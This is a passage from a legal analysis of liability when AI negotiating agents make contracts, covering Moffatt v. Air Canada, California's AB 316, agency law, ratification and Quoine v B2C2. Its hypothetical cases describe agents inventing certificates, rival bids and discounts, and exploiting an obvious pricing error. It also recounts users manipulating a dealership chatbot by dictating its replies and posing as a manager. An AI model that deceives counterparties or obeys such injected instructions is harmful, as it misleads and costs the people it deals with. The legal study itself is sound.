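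Article 8 is much less useful against lies. In Case 1, the seller might invoke it to disown the false certificate, arguing that nobody could have expected its agent to invent one. That argument would fail on the second condition, because the buyer had no reason to suspect that the seller did not expect the claim. The buyer might instead try to disown its own agent's acceptance. But it had expected the agent to buy certified sensors for less than $50, and on the face of the messages the agent did so, even though the goods themselves were not what the buyer expected. In Case 2, the price stays within the range both companies had approved, so the deceived company would struggle to show that the purchase or sale was unexpected.

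The rules may change. In July 2026, UNCITRAL decided to do further work in several fields, including automated contracting, according to the UN Information Service's *UNCITRAL advances dispute settlement and digital trade work at its 59th session*.

### A chatbot's statement in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Common-law judges can attribute a program's statement to a company without relying on any of these texts. The best-known example, outlined in the first section, is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

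The customer, Jake Moffatt, consulted the chatbot on 11 November 2022. It wrongly told Moffatt that customers could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, and it linked to the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto and, a few days later, one for the return. Moffatt applied for the discount well within the 90 days, but the airline refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

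The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. Moffatt did not have to prove that anyone at Air Canada intended to mislead or knew the chatbot was wrong.

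Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The link to the correct policy did not help Air Canada, which could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

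The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02, all in Canadian dollars. The damages are the difference between what Moffatt paid and the estimated cost at the bereavement rate. The tribunal seems to have added the fares incorrectly. The two fares in the decision total $1,640.36, but it used $1,630.36, so Moffatt apparently received $10 too little.

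The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Steve Hedley of University College Cork called it "low-level" in an email to other legal scholars and thought its analysis rather superficial (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman described it as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and there was no oral hearing. Air Canada did not explain what sort of program its chatbot was or produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A better-prepared defendant might have made the case harder to decide.

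The tribunal's refusal to treat the program as a separate speaker also applies between two companies. In Case 1, that would make the false certificate claim the seller's own statement. Other parts of the reasoning need some adapting. The tribunal found a duty of care in the relationship between a service provider and a consumer, and companies bargaining at arm's length do not automatically owe each other the same duty. The point about the website does not transfer directly either, because a negotiating agent sends its own messages rather than displaying information on a public page.

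Reliance would be easier to dispute. Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot, but a business buyer might be able to check a certificate before ordering 10,000 sensors. In Case 3, the seller's own records would have shown that the claimed discount did not exist.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has passed a bill to prohibit the defence that Air Canada tried. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), cites *Moffatt* as an attempt at the defence, and the committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. The state Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, and the bill became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

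The rule is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It bars the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to the text reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The section defines AI to cover machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to generate outputs, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. A negotiating agent easily fits that definition. The bill's supporters were mainly concerned with consumers and children, but the operative words are not limited to them. A company that lost money to another company's agent could presumably rely on the section too, though a defendant might dispute that a bad bargain is the kind of "harm" the legislature meant.

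The bar is narrow, and a defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability, raise any other defence, and argue that someone else was partly at fault. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the point, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025).

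In Case 1, the seller could not defend itself by saying that its agent invented the certificate on its own. It could still argue that the buyer would have bought the sensors anyway, that an invented certificate was unforeseeable, or that the developer shares the blame. These arguments may cover much of what a seller would have said in an autonomy defense. The committee also stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. In a fraud suit, the seller can presumably still argue that nobody at the company knew the statement was false, because that disputes part of the buyer's case and does not depend on blaming the AI.

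### A valid deal won by a lie

In Case 1, the false claim about the certificate is attributed to the seller and the acceptance to the buyer. Unless the buyer can get out of the contract, it owes $490,000 for sensors it may not be able to use lawfully.

The electronic-contracting texts were deliberately limited to that. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws stressed that UETA is "NOT a general contracting statute", and section 10 leaves an agent's own errors largely to the law of mistake. UNCITRAL's article 9 comes closest to addressing lies, since it mentions "inaccurate, incomplete or false information". But it covers only information about the system's design, operation or use, and it only preserves disclosure duties that other laws impose. It doesn't cover a false statement about a sensor or a rival bid.

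A buyer's lawyer might argue from UETA's comment that intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. If a company can intend to contract by setting up an agent, perhaps it can intend to deceive that way too. However, the drafters were writing only about whether a contract exists, and their reasoning does not clearly help the buyer. Neither sensor company told its agent to lie. If intention comes from programming and use, the seller intended to sell sensors for at least $42 each and did not intend the false certificate.

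## Unauthorized concessions: when a company can refuse its own agent's deal

In Case 3, the false discount claim led the seller's agent to accept $34.30 per sensor, below its $42 floor. The seller wants to refuse the order by arguing that its agent had no authority to accept it. Agency law has detailed rules for that argument when the agent is a person. Lawyers disagree about whether those rules extend to programs, but both sides start from the rules for human agents.

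### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes US case law, and judges often follow it. Under its rules, an agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. An agent has apparent authority if a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning something the principal said or did.

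Instructions never cover everything, so an agent's actual authority includes some discretion. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office about 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. This choice was probably within the assistant's authority, because the boss set a deadline but no budget.

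The sensor seller did set a floor of $42. A human salesperson who knew about it could hardly believe that the company wanted to sell at $34.30, except perhaps by treating the standing discount as a separate policy that overrode the floor. Even then, a careful salesperson would have looked up the customer's account or asked a manager. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) points out that an agent sometimes has a duty to ask. The seller's agent in Case 3 therefore probably lacked actual authority.

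### Why a hidden price floor seldom helps the seller

Suppose nobody lies, and the seller's agent haggles down to $41, which is $1 below the lowest price it has actual authority to accept. The seller gave the agent a sales account, let it send quotes in the company's name and invited buyers to negotiate with it. A buyer would reasonably conclude that the agent could agree a price, and $41 is a plausible price for a $49 sensor. That floor exists only in the agent's settings, where the buyer cannot see it. Under the rules for human agents, the seller must deliver at $41.

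Desai and Riedl explain that this rule exists because nobody could rely on an agent if companies could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the bad ones. English law likewise protects a third party who has no reason to suspect a private limit on an agent's authority. Concealing that its agent acts for anyone would not help a seller either, because under the Restatement a hidden principal cannot rely on private instructions that give its agent less authority than a third party would reasonably expect.

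In 2026, a chatbot called "Quinn" at the car dealership BMW Toronto offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his used X3. According to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5000 Extra for Used X3*, a salesperson soon called to withdraw the offer, and only then did the customer learn that he had been texting with a chatbot. The dealership said Quinn had confused the amount the customer owed on his car loan with the purchase price, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). It reinstated the offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

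The customer had not lied and could not see the dealer's price limits, so he had a respectable argument that the agent had apparent authority. The dealer could have answered that an offer exactly matching the customer's debt should have made him suspicious. Press attention ended the dispute without a ruling on either argument.

### When the buyer's lie produced the price

Apparent authority protects a third party only if that party reasonably believes the agent has authority. DeMott's *Ratification* notes that apparent authority is unavailable if the third party knows the agent lacks actual authority. A third party with good reason to suspect this is in much the same position, because its belief is no longer reasonable.

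Case 3 would favor the seller most if the seller's agent wrote, "I can't go below $42 unless you have a discount on file," and the buyer's agent then invented the discount. The buyer would have received the limit in writing and would have no discount that met the exception. An agent could easily reveal its price floor this way, as buyers' agents revealed their budgets in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

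The result is less certain in Case 3 as it stands, where the seller's agent never mentions a floor. The buyer could argue that sellers sometimes take 30% off an order for 10,000 units, so it had no reason to suspect a limit. But the buyer's agent claimed a discount that the seller had supposedly already granted, rather than asking for a new one, and the seller's agent applied it. The buyer therefore had reason to think that the agent was following an existing policy, not using a general power to cut prices. Any belief that the seller had approved this price also came from the buyer's own statement, not from anything the seller said or did. The seller's argument looks stronger, though a court might prefer to treat the case as misrepresentation, which does not require it to decide what the agent could agree to.

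The buyer will reply that the seller was careless, since a quick check of its own records would have shown that the claim was false. Under a related rule, estoppel, a company that carelessly lets others believe someone is acting for it may be liable to a third party who relied on that belief. But the reliance must be justifiable, which is hard for the buyer to show when its own agent invented the discount.

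### The $1 Chevrolet

In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a software engineer, told the chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealer, to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer with "no takesies backsies". He then offered $1 for a 2024 Tahoe, and the chatbot agreed in those words. According to Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot into 'selling' him a Chevy*, the car was worth over $76,000, and the dealer did not honour the deal and shut the chatbot down. There appears to have been no lawsuit, and no court held that the sale was binding, although commentators sometimes describe it that way.

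Bakke would have had a weak case. He had dictated the chatbot's promise himself, so he could not have shown that the dealer did anything to lead him to believe the chatbot had authority to make it. A reasonable person would also have taken the exchange for a joke, so the claim would probably have failed under the objective theory of agreement before a court considered authority.

Another user of the same chatbot came closer to Case 3. The Decoder reports that Colin Fraser pretended to be a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The price of a 2020 Trax fell from $18,633 to $17,300, a discount of about 7%, which would not have looked unusual on an invoice. If Fraser had tried to enforce that price, the dealer's strongest argument would have been that the supposed approval came from Fraser himself.

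### What a buyer "knows" when only its software saw the messages

Apparent authority requires the third party to believe that the agent has authority. In Case 3 the third party is the buyer, a company, and nobody there believed anything about the seller's agent when the deal was made. Under a literal reading, no sale between two AI agents would meet the definition, not even the honest one at $41, and sellers could refuse any deal their software made below its price floor. A court that applies authority rules to software will more likely ask what a reasonable company would have believed if it had read the messages.

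The court must then decide which facts this imagined reader is assumed to know. The buyer's purchasing manager knows there is no discount but not that the agent claimed one, and the agent's log contains the claim but perhaps nothing about whether it is true. Under the Restatement, a principal generally has notice of what its human agent knows about matters important to the agent's job. If the same rule applied to software, the buyer would have notice both that its agent claimed a discount and that there was none. Even without that rule, a company could hardly say that it reasonably relied on its own software's false statement about its own account.

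Deciding what the software itself knew is harder. Kolt writes that it is unclear how to tell what an AI agent "knows" or "should know", and that researchers don't yet know what knowledge these systems retain. Kolt also cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who would judge AI agents by objective standards instead of searching for real intentions.

An objective standard works well if the seller's agent disclosed its floor price. The buyer's system received and stored the message, so the buyer had reason to know of the limit, however its model interpreted the message. But it should not count as notice if the buyer's agent merely wrote in its log that the seller's floor was "probably around $42". A human buyer who correctly guesses a seller's minimum has not learned that the salesperson lacks authority to go lower. In countries that have enacted it, Article 8 of the UN's Model Law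 also uses a test based on what the other party could reasonably have known, but the test concerns whether the seller expected the action, not whether it had authorised it.

### Whether authority rules apply to software at all

The Restatement's commentary, in a passage that Kolt quotes, says that a program cannot be a principal or an agent and that, at present, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, agrees that a program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as a go-between. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* took a similar approach when it treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

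Kolt observes that the phrase "at present" leaves room for a different rule as technology advances, and that the commentary cites only one supporting article and none of the earlier opposing work. John Fischer had argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent if a company uses it like one. Matthew Scherer later made the related point that agency law already expects agents to exercise discretion and sometimes to disobey. Anthony Bellia thought that a company and a bot with actual authority would not be recognisable as principal and agent. Shawn Bayern considers agency law a needless complication.

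For most sales, it makes no difference whether the law treats the AI agent as a tool or applies agency rules by analogy. A tool has no authority to exceed, so its acceptance is the seller's acceptance. Under agency rules, apparent authority usually produces the same contract. The results differ when the buyer knew, or should have known, of the seller's limit on the agent.

| | The program is a tool | Agency rules apply by analogy |
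|---|---|---|
| Sale at $41, floor hidden, no lie | Binds the seller | Binds the seller through apparent authority |
| Sale at $41, buyer knows of the $42 floor | Binds the seller unless the law of mistake helps it | Does not bind the seller unless it approves the sale later |
| Case 3: sale at $34.30 after the false discount claim | Binds the seller unless it cancels for misrepresentation or mistake | Probably does not bind the seller unless it approves the sale later |

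The seller in Case 3 may well escape the contract under either approach, but the choice affects who has the burden of proof. Under agency rules, the buyer generally has to prove that the agent had authority, while under the tool approach the seller has to prove its grounds for cancelling. The choice could also decide who owns any sensors the buyer has already resold, because the contract is at most voidable under the tool approach but may never have existed under agency rules.

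Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, objects that agency law stops being useful just when AI systems are hardest to control, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. The objection is strongest when an honest buyer fails to show that the agent had apparent authority. A human agent who exceeds their authority can become personally liable for the deal, as Desai and Riedl note, so the buyer could pursue that agent instead. But the buyer can't recover anything from an AI agent, because it owns nothing. This is a good reason to prefer the tool approach, at least when the counterparty did nothing wrong.

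### Borrowing from agency law without adopting it

Some recent scholarship uses agency law mainly as a guide to how developers should build AI agents. Kolt calls it an "analytic lens" and does not examine how it would apply to software in court. One concern is that instructions are always incomplete. A user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform has not said which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. Kolt suggests building agents that are uncertain about what their principals want and so more likely to ask.

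The seller's instructions in Case 3 were clear about price but did not cover customers who claim existing discounts. An agent of the kind Kolt describes might have asked a manager instead of making the $34.30 sale. That possibility helps in judging whether the seller set up its agent sensibly, but it does not decide whether the buyer can enforce the price. Desai and Riedl similarly criticized an earlier version of Kolt's article for leaving out the people on the other side of the deal.

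They view AI agents as tools and argue that agency law should inform their governance "only by analogy". They note that penalties do not deter software, and they worry that treating it as a person could one day shield companies from liability. They would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, partly through APIs, the defined channels programs use to make requests of each other.

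For Case 3, this is the most practical of the proposals. The seller's order system could check every claimed discount against the customer database and reject any order below $42, whatever the agent had written. This check helps less once the agents have agreed, because if the seller's agent writes that it accepts $34.30 and the order system then rejects the order, the buyer can say the contract already existed. To prevent that argument, the seller would have to tell buyers beforehand that only a confirmation from the order system counts as acceptance.

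*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that an AI agent would be unfit to serve as a legal agent even if the law made it a person. The model's trainer, its host, the product's developer and the user all shape what it does, so its loyalty is divided. In the paper's hypothetical example, a literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. The paper concludes that the only plausible legal agent is LitAI itself, with full responsibility for what its software does.

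If the sensor seller licenses an AI agent and runs it on its own account, then under this reasoning the seller has no agent in the legal sense, only software. If the seller instead hires a sales firm that uses its own AI agent to negotiate, the firm is a legal person and can be the seller's agent, so the ordinary rules apply to it. An honest buyer could rely on the firm's apparent authority, and the seller could then claim its loss from the firm for exceeding the $42 limit. How much the seller recovered might depend on the firm's terms of service, since, according to the paper, providers often use these to cap their liability.

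*Mobley v. Workday* fits this second arrangement, although people sometimes cite it as a ruling that AI can be an agent. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday itself, not its software, was an agent of the employers, which had allegedly given Workday the job of screening applicants. The judge decided only that Mobley's allegations were enough for the case to continue, and did not rule on whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

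### How a company can approve a bad deal by accident

A seller that can refuse the $34.30 order may lose that right by ratifying the order. Ratification means approving an unauthorised act afterwards, so that it takes effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority", according to the definition reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*. Ratification can also make a principal liable for an agent's wrongs, including fraud.

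The principal must know what it is approving. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" with full knowledge of the relevant events. DeMott gives the example of *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment, but the court held that he had not clearly ratified it and that the facts needed further investigation.

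A company does not normally ratify a deal just by staying silent, but DeMott describes situations in which it can. The parties' past dealings may lead the other side to take a failure to object as consent. Keeping the benefits of the deal can also imply consent. If a company appears to have ratified the deal and the other side reasonably relies on that, the company may be unable to deny the ratification later.

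Automation makes this risk worse. Suppose the sensor order goes through at 2 a.m., warehouse software ships 2,000 sensors at 8 a.m., and billing software invoices them at $34.30. A sales manager reads the log at 10 a.m. The first shipment probably does not ratify the sale, because nobody with power to approve it knew about the false discount. If the manager understands what happened and lets the other 8,000 ship the next day, the seller has very likely ratified the sale.

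Under the tool approach, the seller has nothing to ratify, because the sale was the seller's own act from the start. But a seller that wants to cancel for misrepresentation can also lose that right by carrying on with the deal after learning the truth, so it needs to act just as quickly.

The manager should therefore stop further shipments and automatic invoices, save both agents' messages, and check the claimed discount against the customer's account. The seller should then tell the buyer in writing that it does not accept the order at $34.30, return any payment, and ask for the delivered sensors back. The seller cannot keep the order and invoice it at $42, because it must ratify a contract as a whole or not at all. A price of $42 would be a new offer, which the buyer can refuse.

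The seller takes a risk if it waits to see whether the market moves. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option because the principal can check whether the deal has become attractive before committing itself. If the price of similar sensors fell to $33, the seller might be glad of a sale at $34.30. But the longer it holds the buyer's money without objecting, the more its silence looks like consent.

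Some companies will honour the price anyway to keep a customer. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who did so when his company's software quoted the wrong prices. A seller that does this should state in writing that it is a one-time exception, because repeatedly tolerating concessions can give the agent authority to make more.

A seller that corrects its agent's settings must also tell counterparties about the limit. Under the Restatement, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as counterparties can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. The seller could, for example, have the agent open every negotiation with a notice that any discount of more than 10% needs a manager's written confirmation. Buyers would then know that the agent could not go below $44.10 on its own, and the $42 floor would stay private.

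## Mistaken consent: when one side's program profits from the other's error

In Case 4, the seller's agent quotes $4.90 for a $49 sensor. The buyer's agent logs the price as a probable error and accepts it. The buyer's side has not lied, and if a court treats the seller's agent as a tool, the seller cannot argue that the agent lacked authority. The seller's best remaining argument is unilateral mistake, which depends on what the buyer knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading judgment on how that rule works when programs make the contract. The five judges disagreed about whose knowledge counts, and the programs involved were much simpler than an AI agent.

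### Mispriced printers and new oats

Under the objective theory of agreement, a company's mistake does not normally release it from a contract unless the other party knows the offer is not what the company means. *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess* (Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, 2019) describes *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), in which a Singapore seller mistakenly advertised a S$3,854 laser printer online for S$66. Buyers ordered hundreds before the seller noticed. They lost their claim to the printers because the court found that each had known the price was wrong.

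*Digilandmall* recognised two forms of unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. Actual knowledge includes wilful blindness, meaning a deliberate refusal to look at the obvious. The second form comes from equity, a body of rules that judges developed to soften the common law. It requires only constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable person in the other party's position would have known of the mistake. But that party must also have behaved unconscionably, and the contract is then voidable, not void. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal, English law appears to have no equitable form, so a seller there has fewer grounds for escaping the contract if it cannot prove actual knowledge.

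The mistake usually has to be about a term of the contract. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a farmer sold oats to a racehorse trainer after showing the trainer's manager a sample. The trainer wanted old oats, discovered that these were new, and refused to complete the purchase. The English judges ordered a new trial because the jury might have misunderstood the legal test. For the trainer to avoid the contract, the farmer had to know that the trainer believed the farmer was *promising* old oats, not just that the trainer believed the oats were old.

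The price in Case 4 is plainly a term. In Case 2, a buyer deceived by an invented rival bid knows what price it has agreed to and is wrong only about the reason for paying it. In Case 3, the seller's agent agreed to $34.30 and was wrong about whether the buyer had a discount. Because neither of these mistakes is about a term, neither company could rely on unilateral mistake at common law, even if the counterparty knew the whole truth. Misrepresentation fits both cases better.

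### The trades in *Quoine v B2C2*

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell to keep trading active. Its Quoter Program set its prices using data from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update them in the program, which stopped receiving this data and placing orders. Nobody received an alert because the notification setting was off. Over the next six days, the orders already on the exchange gradually ran out.

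B2C2, another market-maker, used a program that priced one cryptocurrency, ether, in another, bitcoin. The program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were too few orders, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, although the market rate was about 0.04. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who designed almost all of the software, had added the fallback price so that the program would keep running.

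On the night of 19 April, because of the shortage of orders, the exchange's software flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay ether they had borrowed from Quoine. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the 12 or so bitcoin it would have received at the market rate. One of the two customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account.

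At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, although its terms described a filled order as "irreversible", and B2C2 sued. A notice on Quoine's website had warned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the notice was not part of the contract because Quoine had not done enough to bring it to users' attention. That left Quoine's argument that the trades were void or voidable for mistake. Quoine was not a party to the trades, but the judges assumed that it could use this defence. Four of the five rejected it and held Quoine liable for breach of contract.

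### The majority: look to the programmer

The majority had two reasons, either of which would have defeated the common-law claim. The first, at paragraphs 114 and 115, was that the customers had made no mistake about a term. Both programs had worked as designed, and the exchange's software had placed orders to buy at whatever the best price turned out to be. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, but that was a mistake about the circumstances of the contract, like the trainer's belief about the oats.

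This reasoning is less of an obstacle for the seller in Case 4. The customers' orders in *Quoine* had no price limit, whereas the sensor seller told its agent to accept no less than $42. The $4.90 quote was not what the seller meant to offer, so it is more like the S$66 printer price in *Digilandmall*. The buyer could reply, with some support from *Quoine*, that the seller's mistake was to assume its agent would work properly. But any seller whose website shows the wrong price could have made the same assumption about its website, and the seller in *Digilandmall* won.

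In paragraph 114, the majority also remarked on lies. Suppose company A accepts company C's offer because company B lied to it. If C neither knew of the lie nor took part in it, the majority could not see how the lie would undo the contract between A and C. In the sensor trade, B might be a market-data service whose AI agent falsely tells the seller's agent that sensor prices have collapsed. If the seller then accepts $43 from a buyer unaware of this, the sale stands, and the seller must pursue the data service. The remark does not protect the buyer in Case 3. Its staff may have known nothing about the invented discount, but its own agent made the claim, so the buyer would struggle to describe itself as uninvolved.

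The majority's second reason was that B2C2 did not know of any mistake. Quoine had proposed asking what the parties would have known if they had met on a trading floor that night. The majority rejected this at paragraph 97 as "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade without meeting. At paragraph 98, it looked instead to the programmer's knowledge, because a deterministic program does only what its programmer set it up to do.

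Under paragraph 99, that knowledge counts from the time of programming until the contract forms, because a programmer, or someone running the program, might discover a mistake later and leave the program running to profit from it. Under the test in paragraph 103, a court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that nobody would ever accept the offer except by mistake, and whether the programmer meant to profit from such mistakes.

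Boonen easily passed this test. He had twice lowered the fallback price, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that the price was mainly meant to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that Boonen thought trades at that price unlikely. He had not considered how the exchange treated customers with loans and did not know about the password problem. The majority thought his email urgently reporting the breakdown, if anything, helped B2C2, since someone who had planned to exploit a breakdown would be unlikely to send one.

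Paragraph 104 describes the test differently, which leaves it somewhat unsettled. In that version, it is enough that the programmer foresaw, or should have foreseen, that a mistake "might arise" and designed the program to exploit it. For example, a purchasing program might search the web for misplaced decimal points and buy at once. Some of its purchases will be genuine clearance sales, so its offers are not accepted *only* by sellers who have made a mistake. The program would therefore pass the test in paragraph 103 but fail the one in paragraph 104. The second version must be closer to what the judges meant, since otherwise a few genuine sales would excuse a program built to exploit errors.

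### The dissent: ask a reasonable trader

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term and that the common law offered no remedy. But he thought equity did, because the error was as fundamental in human terms as the one in *Digilandmall*.

He objected at paragraph 192 that the programmer test, as the trial judge had applied it, ignores the circumstances of the actual trade. When two people make a contract and one says "per pound" instead of "per piece", the other can tell from the state of the market that the word is wrong. The trial judge had looked only at what Boonen expected when he wrote the program, not at the market on the night of the trades. The majority would also count anything that Boonen or an operator learned before the contracts formed, but no person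 was watching when the programs traded. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," the dissenting judge wrote at paragraph 193, and using them should not mean accepting the results of an obvious malfunction.

Mance would instead ask what a reasonable trader would have thought, knowing what was happening. If the only possible explanation was a fundamental error, the contract would be voidable. The answer was easy in *Quoine* because Boonen had reached that conclusion himself by the morning. Mance did not decide what should happen if a party did not realise there had been an error but should have. He also thought it unconscionable for a trader to keep a windfall after realising that it resulted from a major error, even if the trader did nothing to cause it.

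Quoine's carelessness did not change his mind. He pointed out that a mouse eating a cable could have caused the same breakdown. He weighed Quoine's errors against its possible loss of millions of dollars and B2C2's matching windfall, and noted that nobody had suggested that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or anyone else. He preferred to treat the trades as voidable rather than void so that a court could protect later buyers, because a program might resell what it had bought before any person noticed. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

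The majority answered that the parties had agreed to trade without reviewing each contract, and a court should not give one of them "another last look" at the terms. This is a good argument for an anonymous exchange, where each trade may lead to many others within seconds. It is weaker for an order of 10,000 sensors, which a manager could easily review and a warehouse will take hours or days to ship.

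### Low and Mik's objection and the court's reply

Low and Mik published their criticism of the programmer test after the trial judge had adopted it. They argued that a company using automation does not know that it is making a contract, so it cannot know at that moment that the other side is mistaken. In their view, looking back to the programmer does not help, because nobody can foresee a particular future error "a la Nostradamus". They also objected that the judge had confused knowledge with motive by investigating whether Boonen had meant to exploit errors, which turned the doctrine of mistake into a weak version of deceit.

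Low and Mik illustrated the unfairness by reversing the roles in *Digilandmall*. In the real case, a seller using an automated website could escape its pricing error because human buyers had noticed it. If a person had made the error and a program had bought the printers, the person would have found it practically impossible to prove that the program's owner knew of the error, so the same mistake would bind a human seller but not an automated one. Low and Mik would have used the hypothetical meeting that the trial judge rejected.

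The appeal judges replied at paragraphs 102 to 104 that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not the exact one, and that anything the programmer or operator learns before the contract forms also counts. That answers the Nostradamus point for programs built to look for errors, but not the reversed printer case if the buyer's program buys any printer under S$4,000. Its programmer may never have thought about pricing errors, so the sale at S$66 would stand, although any human buyer would have known better. The judges also did not fully deal with the complaint about motive, since their test still depends on whether the programmer was acting to take advantage. Mance pointed out that staying silent while knowing of the mistake has traditionally been enough at common law.

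### When the program can recognise the mistake

The majority looked to the programmer because a deterministic program's output can be traced to a decision by its programmer, which is not true of an AI agent's output. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, had left room for a different rule where a computer could be said "to have a mind of its own". In his 2026 speech *Adapting Commercial Law for the Advent of AI*, Philip Jeyaretnam, president of the Singapore International Commercial Court, said that a similar dispute over AI agents was "surely just a matter of time". He described Mance as suggesting that the reasonable-trader test may suit autonomous systems better, but stressed that this was a passing remark by one judge of five, in a case about a deterministic program.

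The word "non-deterministic" can mislead here. In *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, Jonathan Tan (2022) uses it for systems that keep adjusting their internal weights after deployment. He excludes neural networks with fixed weights because, in theory, they always give the same output for the same input. Most language models in use have fixed weights, so they fall outside his definition, although they usually choose each word partly at random and can answer the same message differently. Even if a deployer switched off the randomness, nobody would have decided in advance how the agent should respond to a quote of $4.90, so the reason for looking to the programmer would still be missing.

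It is also unclear who an AI agent's programmer would be. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Do androids dream of electric sheep?* (2019) pointed out that the test is harder to apply when a team wrote the software, and harder still when the computer sets its own price limits. The engineers who trained the model, the company that built the purchasing product and the manager who typed the instructions all contributed to the sensor buyer's agent, but the engineers have never heard of the sensor deal. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) cites a better suggestion from Harsimar Dhanoa, who compares a programmer to a lawyer acting for a client. The court should concentrate on what the contracting company knew, particularly if it chose a widely available tool.

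**The deployer's knowledge.** If only the knowledge of the buyer's staff counts, the seller in Case 4 probably loses. Nobody at the buyer read the quote before the agent accepted it, and an instruction to get a low price is not an instruction to exploit errors. The seller would have a stronger case if the manager had told the agent never to query a price in the buyer's favour, or had seen it accept obvious errors before and left it running. Either fact would fit within the majority's test. Tan expects actual knowledge to be so hard to prove against users of such systems that equity, which has a lower standard, will become pivotal.

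Cheong and Zou would make constructive knowledge easier to prove by asking whether a reasonable deployer should have foreseen that its *system* would harm the people dealing with it. Their proposal concerns unconscionability and mainly protects customers who cannot understand or challenge an opaque system, so a sensor manufacturer is not the obvious beneficiary. But they also discuss "systems intentionality", the idea that a company's way of working can reveal its intention. If the buyer had once required its agent to confirm suspiciously low quotes, then removed the check because it was losing bargains, that decision would be good evidence of what the company intended.

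**The agent's log.** A court could instead treat the agent's note of a "probable error" as the buyer's own knowledge. The note was in the buyer's system before the contract formed, and if an employee had written it, the seller would almost certainly win. Being unsure whether the price was a mistake would not protect the buyer either. In Tan's account, a party is wilfully blind if it had a "real reason" to suppose there was a mistake and deliberately did not ask. An employee who wrote that note and then accepted without asking would meet that test.

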